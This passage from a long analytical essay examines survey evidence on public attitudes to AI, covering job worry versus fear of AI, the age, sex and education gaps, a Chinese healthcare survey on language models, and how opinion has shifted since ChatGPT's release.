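This can't explain much of the gap between countries, though. The British difference in worry is 11 points, while the gap in expected replacement between Thailand and Germany is 48. Even if every Thai respondent had been a graduate and no German had, an 11-point difference would account for less than a quarter of that gap. It is also hard to say whose jobs are at risk. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a May 2026 paper, shows that current models' forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely.

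A third explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, which would raise both the share who expect replacement and the share who are excited, and so create the pattern by itself. It probably contributes something, but Ipsos asks how likely replacement is, not whether people agree with a statement about it, and a gap of 48 points is several times larger than most estimates of the effect. The 61-country poll, which compared people who were worried with people who were not, also produced a similar ranking of countries.

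The last explanation is that people in countries keen on AI use it more, as the Melbourne study found among employees, and so know better what it can do. A worker who has watched a chatbot write a week's reports in an afternoon could reasonably be impressed by it and also doubt that their job will last.

Two results count against a link between using AI and expecting to lose one's job. In the British trial by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT didn't make people feel that their own job was at greater risk. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about half of internet users in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their job, as did two thirds in India and South Korea. Yet just under half of Americans used generative AI tools, compared with a majority in the Asia-Pacific region. The statement in this survey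 was weaker than the one in the Ipsos poll, since "might" includes a small chance.

Hope of a better job has the most direct support of the four explanations, and it fits the broader finding that countries keen on AI and countries wary of it differ mostly in how excited people are about it. But nobody has measured all four in the same people, and several may apply at once.

### Worry for the economy and worry for oneself

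People worry much more about what AI will do to other people's jobs than to their own. In the King's College London survey, 69% of British workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, and 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found a similar gap in the United States and Germany, where most people saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

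These answers don't contradict each other. If AI removed one job in five, four workers in five would keep theirs, but everyone would be in an economy with higher unemployment. People might also lose pay or find it harder to change jobs even if AI didn't replace them.

Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with AI. Ipsos iSay reports that 71% of people worldwide expected their personal future to improve, while 49% expected the economy to. People usually know their own circumstances but get most of their information about the economy from the news, which has more to report when things go badly.

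Employers show the same gap, even though they would be the ones replacing workers. King's College London also surveyed 506 senior decision-makers at British businesses about a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. While 59% thought this at least fairly likely, only 26% expected AI to replace at least a quarter of the entry-level roles in their own organisation over the next three years. Because the periods differ, some employers may expect the cuts to come after those three years. Otherwise, many expect other firms to make cuts that they won't make themselves.

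People also seem to expect job losses to fall on particular groups of workers. When asked who was most at risk, 38% of the British public chose junior and entry-level workers in professional roles, and 12% chose senior managers and executives. Nearly half (46%) thought AI would replace computer programmers or reduce their number. Most people are neither programmers nor junior professionals, so they can expect these losses without fearing for their own jobs.

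### The argument that worry about jobs does cause hostility

In Britain, fear for jobs appears to have turned people against AI. In the King's survey, 57% of the public believed that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminates. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, 41% were afraid of it, and 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* blames years of frightening predictions by AI companies' executives.

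Worry about job losses and fear of AI overlap less than this account suggests. Since 69% of the public were worried about the economic impact of job losses and 41% were afraid of AI, at least 28% were worried about that impact without saying they were afraid of AI.

Comparing the groups in the King's study is more informative:

| Group | Worried about the economic impact of job losses | Expect far more jobs lost than created | Excited about new job opportunities from AI |
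|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 69% | 57% | 28% |
| Workers | 69% | 54% | 35% |
| People aged 16 to 29 | 69% | 56% | 46% |
| University students | 68% | 55% | 56% |
| Employers | 63% | 37% | 69% |

Students were about as worried as the general public and more likely to expect civil unrest over job losses (34% against 22%). Yet 43% of them thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. Groups that are keen on AI differ from wary groups far more in their excitement about new opportunities than in their worry, and the pattern is similar between countries.

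Students were less likely than the public to answer "don't know" to the question about jobs lost and created (12% against 26%). Among those who gave an opinion, students were somewhat more optimistic about jobs, with 63% expecting far more losses, compared with 77% of the public.

Resentment about who profits doesn't explain hostility to AI any better. Among the public, 65% thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, but so did 58% of employers, who are much keener on AI.

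In the United States, expectations of job loss have risen while concern about AI has barely changed, which also counts against the argument. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, a rise well outside the margin of error. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, and the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%.

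If expecting job losses were a strong cause of concern, concern should have risen by more than that. But most of the people who became pessimistic about jobs may already have been concerned, and Pew's question doesn't let them report becoming more concerned. Separate ratings of each feeling would show whether their concern grew.

Some AI experts expect AI both to reduce the number of jobs and to improve how people work. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 39% of experts in the United States expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 73% expected it to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, Stanford HAI reports, so at least 12% expected both. The public was more pessimistic on each question, with 64% expecting fewer jobs and 23% expecting a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

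Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, examine how these beliefs fit together for generative AI. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 people in the United States and Canada. Everyone watched a short video showing ChatGPT writing a press release and drafting a reply to a customer. They then read about a company that adopts generative AI and predicted what would happen to its profits, prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and to its workers' skills.

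The researchers used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by their whole pattern of answers. It produced four groups:

| Group | Share | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | AI replaces workers' skills, wages and hiring fall, products get worse and dearer, and only companies gain |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products |
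| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference |

Complementers, the group most favourable to AI, also tended to expect hiring to fall. They differed from Substituters in expecting better products and more capable workers in return. A poll only about jobs would have put many people from both groups in the same category.

The five-item questionnaire gives a similar result for individuals. Its statement about jobs is only weakly related to the other fear statements in the British, Arabic and Chinese samples, and among Arabic speakers it is also partly related to expecting language models to benefit humankind. Cremaschi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schiavo, Businaro and Zancanaro, which found that anxiety about being replaced is common but only weakly predicts whether people accept AI.

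Beliefs about jobs seem to matter for politics. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to favour taxing and regulating AI and to want less immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to favour education and retraining. According to Computing, two thirds in Britain wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation, and majorities backed guaranteed retraining and a levy on firms that replace staff with AI. People can support all of these policies and still be happy to use a chatbot every day.

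### Experiments that tell people about AI and jobs

Several teams have tested whether beliefs about jobs cause attitudes toward AI by giving randomly assigned groups different information and comparing their answers.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Without any prompting, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected an increase. Some participants then read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two.

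In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view, although they may just have been repeating what they had read.

Stronger opinions did not lead to action. Battiston and colleagues offered participants real petitions on Change.org. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign one. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign, but about 3% did. The statements also narrowed disagreement, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on people who were initially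 negative.

Telling people that AI could soon replace workers has little effect on their views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups each read a different year in which experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth read no date. Participants then said when they thought AI would automate their job, how worried they were about losing it, and which policies they supported.

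The forecasts raised worry modestly overall, but only the increase for the 2060 date was statistically significant. Support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more believable. With only about 600 people in each group, the difference between the dates could also be due to chance.

Reassurance may work better. Arntz and colleagues gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labour market. This reduced their concerns, though the effect depended on their prior beliefs. The paper dates from 2022 (revised June 2024), so the information was about an earlier generation of technology. But when Borwein and colleagues told some participants how generative AI might benefit different types of workers, it made no substantial difference to their expectations.

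Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced labour were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics about technology than people who thought it created work, including when the researchers controlled for political views and other traits. They then ran experiments in Britain and the United States in which participants read about a future where AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI, according to the University of Vienna.

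The experiments show that reading a pessimistic text about jobs can lower stated trust for at least a few minutes. Pessimism about jobs still may not explain the European survey result, because people who are already dissatisfied with their government may also expect it to handle AI badly.

These researchers mostly measured worry about work, trust in institutions and support for policies, so it is unclear whether people also became more afraid of AI. Any of the teams could find out by adding "I fear artificial intelligence" to the questions people answer after reading the text. If a pessimistic text about jobs raised the forecast of job losses by two points out of ten but did not change personal fear, that would be a good reason to remove the job statement from the fear score.

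## Age, sex and education, and how opinion has moved since ChatGPT

Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country, and some of the widest gaps are between age groups. In most of the 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues analysed, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be more concerned than excited about AI. In Greece, 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group felt this way. That 41-point gap is wider than the gap between the most concerned countries in the survey (the United States and Italy, at 50%) and the least concerned (South Korea, at 16%). The age gap in the United States was small but statistically significant.

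Women were warier than men in some countries, including Britain, and people with less education were warier in about half the countries. In many countries, older people were less likely to answer, which lowers the share of them recorded as concerned. The age gap among people with an opinion is therefore probably wider than the published one.

### Under-35s in the Ipsos poll

Results from Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the AI Monitor, seem to contradict Pew's. People under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI products (52%) and also the most likely to be excited (56%). But the averages for all ages were 50% and 51%, so under-35s were only two points more nervous than average and five points more excited.

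The figures also come from the report's introduction, which isn't fully reliable. It puts the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs at two thirds or more in every market, but elsewhere the report gives an average of 49% and a figure of 35% for New Zealand.

The Ipsos and Pew findings on age can both be right. If young people have mixed feelings more often than older people, they will rank high on both Ipsos questions and low on Pew's. Ipsos also misses many of the older, offline people who were the most concerned in Pew's Greek sample.

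Younger workers have more reason than older ones for mixed feelings about AI. Ipsos reports that 68% of Generation Z workers and 46% of baby boomer workers in the 2026 poll said AI had saved them time in the past year. Younger people were also more likely to expect AI to replace their job.

### The gap between men and women

Ipsos found that men were generally more positive about AI than women. Morning Consult found that 25% of men and 12% of women in the United States felt very positive about it. The British figures from King's College London are more useful because they include students.

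| "AI will improve my life" | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 41% |
| Men | 32% | 34% |
| Female university students | 40% | 32% |
| Male university students | 57% | 21% |

Male and female students are similar in age and education, yet the gap between them (17 points) is wider than the gap in the general public (10 points). Differences in age or schooling therefore can't be the main cause. The students' subjects might matter, since more men study computing and engineering. The gap was nine points when students rated whether AI would improve their work.

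Men may be keener on AI because they use chatbots more. In the Oxford survey, weekly users and everyone else differed by about 20 points on worry and 35 on enthusiasm. If weekly use were 20 points higher among British men than among women, which is a generous assumption, and use caused the whole difference in attitudes, it would explain roughly 4 points of the gap between men and women in worry and 7 points in enthusiasm. That would leave about 11 points of Pew's 15-point British gap in concern unexplained. Use could account for most of the 10-point gap in the King's question, although some of men's extra use may itself be a result of liking AI.

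The gap between men and women has other plausible explanations. Women tend to rate the risks of many technologies, such as nuclear power, higher than men do. They also hold more of the clerical jobs whose tasks chatbots can do, and they are the usual targets of fake sexual images made with AI. But a general difference in how men and women see risk should produce a gap everywhere, and Pew found one in only some countries. Among Arab computing students, the gap was large in Saudi Arabia and small enough to be chance in Kuwait and Jordan.

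### Education and income

People with higher incomes were the least nervous and most positive group in the 2026 Ipsos poll, and used AI tools the most. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) also reported more trust and excitement among people with higher incomes or more education. Still, in 2026, more than a third of people at every income level thought AI would replace their job within five years.

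Most polls find that people with more schooling are keener on AI, but Tully and colleagues found that people who scored worse on a test of AI knowledge were more open to using it. A degree usually brings a higher income and an office job where chatbots are useful, and these may affect attitudes more than understanding how chatbots work does.

### A Chinese survey about language models in healthcare

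Much of the evidence about age, sex and education concerns AI in general, but a large Chinese survey asked specifically about language models. In *Health equity and public acceptance of large language models in healthcare*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 35,861 adults recruited in person in 150 cities between June and September 2024. Respondents read a short description of language models that mentioned answering medical questions, assisting with diagnosis and automating paperwork, then rated their acceptance of these uses from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable). This single rating differs from the acceptance score in the five-item questionnaire, which adds together trust and expected benefit.

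In Li and colleagues' Chinese survey about healthcare, acceptance averaged 64.3. It fell with age, as acceptance of AI does in most of the countries Pew surveyed, and peaked at 69.4 among women aged 18 to 24 and at 67.9 among men aged 30 to 34. Men and women differed by less than four points, so the gap found in Britain and America was almost absent. Men and women may agree more about healthcare than about other uses of AI, or Chinese men and women may differ less about AI in general. The survey can't settle which, because it asked only about healthcare.

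The researchers tested 139 possible predictors of acceptance. These are some of the results, with other traits in the model held constant:

| Trait | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rates own social status higher | 0.19 |
| Has used digital health services before | 0.15 |
| Grew up in a better-off family | 0.13 |
| Higher self-efficacy | 0.12 |
| Better at finding and using health information online | 0.06 |
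| Higher income per person | 0.02 |
| More severe symptoms of attention deficit disorder | −0.08 |
| Older | −0.09 |

A coefficient of 0.19 means that people one standard deviation above average in perceived status rated acceptance 0.19 standard deviations higher. If it were a simple correlation, it would explain under 4% of the variation. With almost 36,000 people, even a coefficient of 0.02 can easily be statistically significant, so most of the 75 significant predictors matter very little.

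Income was a weak predictor, and education was not a significant one. The strongest predictor was where people placed themselves on a seven-point ladder of social status. These ratings may be accurate, and people who feel secure may be readier to try new services. But people rated both their own self-efficacy and their own status, so a tendency to give generous ratings could also produce these links.

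People with chronic illnesses, who might gain most from medical advice on demand, were slightly less accepting than average (62.4). People with depression averaged 60.1. Acceptance varied more by region, from 55.5 in Inner Mongolia to 72.3 in Jilin.

The survey by Li and colleagues is only partly representative, although they call it that. Its recruits were young, and 42% of them were students. The researchers weighted the answers to match the census on age and sex, but 45% of the weighted sample had a university education, compared with about 15% of China's population with any college education at the 2020 census. The electronic questionnaire may also have put off people who struggle with digital devices. Since people with experience of digital health services were more accepting, the true national average is probably somewhat below 64.

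The researchers' attempt to identify likely acceptors, defined as people who gave a rating of 80 or more, also worked poorly. They used a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no splits on traits such as past use of digital health services. It classified 68% of people correctly. Its published error rates imply that about 35% of people were acceptors, so labelling everyone a non-acceptor would have been right about 65% of the time. Traits like age and status describe differences between groups reasonably well, but they are poor predictors of what any one person thinks.

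### The jump in 2023

The biggest recorded change in opinion came between December 2021 and May to June 2023, when the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by an average of 12 points across the 24 countries that Ipsos polled both times. Ipsos attributes the change to the "earthquake" of ChatGPT's release and finds little movement since.

Nervousness averaged 50% in Ipsos (2024), 53% in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) and 50% in 2026. Those averages cover different sets of countries, so the table below uses only the 29 countries with figures for all four years.

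| Average of the same 29 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made nervous by AI products | 52% | 51% | 53% | 51% |
| Excited by them | 53% | 52% | 52% | 49% |
| See more benefits than drawbacks | 54% | 54% | 56% | 54% |

Nervousness is where it was three years ago, although chatbots can do far more than they could in 2023.

The first two Ipsos polls were 18 months apart, a period that also included the invasion of Ukraine and a surge in inflation, so they can't show on their own that ChatGPT was responsible. Pew Research Center's American polls narrow down the timing. Pew found 37% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%. Pew reworded the question after 2021, but the 2021 and 2022 results differ by only one point, so the new wording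 can't explain the jump. The polls can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the news coverage that came with it, including prominent warnings from AI researchers in the spring of 2023.

Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since, even though the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). If hearing more about AI or seeing it improve made people steadily more concerned, concern should have kept rising. Perhaps people formed their expectations of AI in 2023, and later advances only matched them.

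People also now think of different technology when they answer the same survey question about AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they heard "AI", about three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Nobody could have had ChatGPT in mind in 2021, because it had not been released. Part of the rise in concern about AI may therefore come from people rating a different technology.

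A percentage that stays the same can also hide stronger feelings among people who were already wary. Morning Consult, whose survey question offers several degrees of trust, found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose by nine points in a year to 36%. Views on particular consequences can change quickly too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed mostly the same Americans twice, opposition to new data centres near their homes rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country hardly changed.

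Opinion cooled a little in many countries over the past year. In 17 of the 28 countries Ipsos compares, people were less likely than in 2025 to see more benefits than drawbacks. Germany had the steepest fall, from 49% to 37%, which erased its whole gain since 2022. Indonesia fell from 85% to 77%, while Colombia rose from 58% to 63%. Across the 29 countries, excitement and nervousness each fell by about two points, so people seem to have become less interested in AI products without becoming more afraid of them.

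Trust in government has changed much more than concern has. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats and people who lean Democratic with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. National concern rose by only one point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust in regulators determines how much people fear AI. A proper test would need concern broken down by party.

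### Young Americans

The American average has stayed stable while age groups have moved in opposite directions. The table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
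| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Every age group became more concerned between 2022 and 2023. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. For the first time, a majority of under-30s are mainly concerned, and the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Pew highlights only the rise in concern among under-30s. Each age group is much smaller than the full sample, so its figures are less precise, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen in three polls running.

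The age divide seen in Greece, where the old are wary and the young are not, has nearly vanished in the United States. The gap between the youngest and oldest American groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked a different question, also found little difference between generations. The share who were very or somewhat concerned about AI was 78% in Generation Z, 81% among millennials, 79% in Generation X and 82% among baby boomers.

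The usual explanation for young people's anger about AI is jobs. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that young people are angry because AI is worsening prospects for entry-level workers, and notes that the oldest members of Generation Z are the angriest. Pew's data fit this explanation, as the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, more than in any other age group.

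Annenberg's figures suggest that concern about AI extends beyond jobs. They show how many people in each age group expected AI to have a negative effect on each area over the next ten years.

| Area | 18–29 | 65 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 67% | 35% | 32 |
| Household utility costs | 53% | 25% | 28 |
| Education and skills | 51% | 29% | 22 |
| Creative arts | 53% | 32% | 21 |
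| Accuracy of news online | 63% | 43% | 20 |
| Employment and jobs | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| Privacy and data security | 72% | 64% | 8 |

Young adults and older people both expected harm to jobs more often than harm to most other areas, and they differed most about the environment. Among people who were working, about 33% of those aged 18 to 29 were worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49. That question isn't ideal for testing Hrynowski's explanation, though, because it doesn't apply to graduates who can't find a first job.

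The shift may extend beyond the United States. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers. But not all young Europeans share it. Only 18% of young Greeks were mainly concerned in 2025, and British students are much keener on AI than the British public.

### Whether wary users undermine the idea that use reassures

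Young Americans use chatbots more than older ones, so their growing concern seems to count against the view that trying a language model makes people calmer. The best evidence on regular users comes from a Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation (2026). Among daily users, 44% said AI made them excited and 38% hopeful, compared with 4% and 2% of those who never used it. But daily users had become significantly less positive over the year. Across the whole age group, the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%.

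Among these young people, daily AI users like it far more than the others do, but less than daily users did a year ago. Using AI may still make people less wary of it, since something else, such as bad news about jobs, could have made everyone warier. But the decline refutes the hope that opinion will improve by itself as more people start using chatbots.

Annenberg's figures show how strongly something else can outweigh use. In the summer of 2026, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, as did 30% of those aged 65 and over. Use was related to the answers in the expected way:

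| Used AI in the past month | Expect a negative impact, February–March | Expect a negative impact, June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 46% | 54% |
| Once to a few times | 47% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 29% |

If people's answers depended only on how much they used AI, the summer figures would imply that about 38% of adults under 30 and 42% of over-65s, who use it less, were negative about it. Instead, the younger group was 17 points more negative than the older one. Users may still be less negative than non-users within each age group, but among Americans in 2026, being young affects attitudes more than using a chatbot does.

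People moving between groups could explain why the same table shows calmer users and more hostile non-users after four months. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If people who turned against AI stopped using it, they would make the non-users more negative and leave the remaining users more positive, even if chatbots had reassured no one. The changes among users are also small enough to be partly chance.

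Lack of interest seems to keep more people from using chatbots than fear does. Among the half of American adults who don't use them, six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. If using chatbots does calm people, the effect will mostly reach those who were already interested.

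Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer, so its researchers could check whether those who stopped using AI had already been more negative in the spring, and whether those who started became less negative by the summer.
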